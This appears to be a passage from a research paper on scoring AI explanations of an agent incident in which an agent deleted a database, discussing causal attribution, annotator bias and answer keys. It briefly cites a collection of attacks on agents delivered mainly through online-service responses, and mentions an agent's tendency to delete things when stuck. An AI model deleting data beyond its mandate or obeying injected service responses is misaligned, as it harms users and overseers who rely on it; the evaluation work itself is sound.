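**Which factor would you change?** Many engineers would probably choose the permission, since it is the easier of the two to fix. The only evidence here comes from psychology. In a study by Girotto and colleagues, people read about a man who got home too late to save his wife because he stopped at a bar and met three delays he could not control. When asked to undo one event, they overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar, regardless of whether it was unusual or where it came in the sequence. Kahneman and Tversky found that the answer also depends on whose perspective people take. In their story about a fatal collision, people who imagined themselves in the other driver's family more often undid that driver's actions.

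An administrator, an employee and a model developer could therefore give different but equally reasonable answers about the database. Their answers can help a company choose a repair but shouldn't affect a faithfulness score.

| Question | Ambiguous instruction | Write permission | What the answer should score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would removing it have changed the outcome? | Yes | Yes | Faithfulness |
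| How much did it matter? | 42.5 | 47.5 | Faithfulness, if the explanation ranks or weighs causes |
| Would you change it? | Probably second choice | Probably first choice | Usefulness for repairs |

An explanation that names only the instruction would get full marks for naming a real cause but would cover only 47% of the total effect. One that names only the permission would cover 53%. Under the one-cause answer key described earlier, the first explanation scored 1 and the second scored 0.

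### When to show annotators the frequencies

Annotators who know how common each factor is can avoid some mistakes, such as believing that write permission is rare because company policy forbids it. Miller describes experiments in which Lombrozo asked people to explain a patient's symptoms. They tended to prefer a single disease to a combination of diseases, even when the combination was more likely. Telling them how common each disease was weakened this preference, and telling them the probability of the combination weakened it further. However, those participants had to work out which causes were present, which the database annotators already know. No experiment described here tests how showing frequencies affects people's judgments of AI explanations.

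Showing annotators the true frequencies could even strengthen the bias, because the formulas for causal selection predict that annotators who know them will favor the rare instruction more firmly. It would be safer to show frequencies only for the question about what to change, where they help annotators predict how often a repair would prevent a deletion.

The frequencies should also come from ordinary use, because those in a test collection depend on what its builders included. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a collection of attacks on agents in which 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services. That share nearly matches the 84.6% of labeled test tasks that delivered their attacks that way, so it isn't evidence that such responses are especially dangerous.

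Reruns can test only the factors that somebody lists. If annotators overlook a constant factor, such as the agent's tendency to delete things when it gets stuck, an explanation that correctly names it will lose marks.
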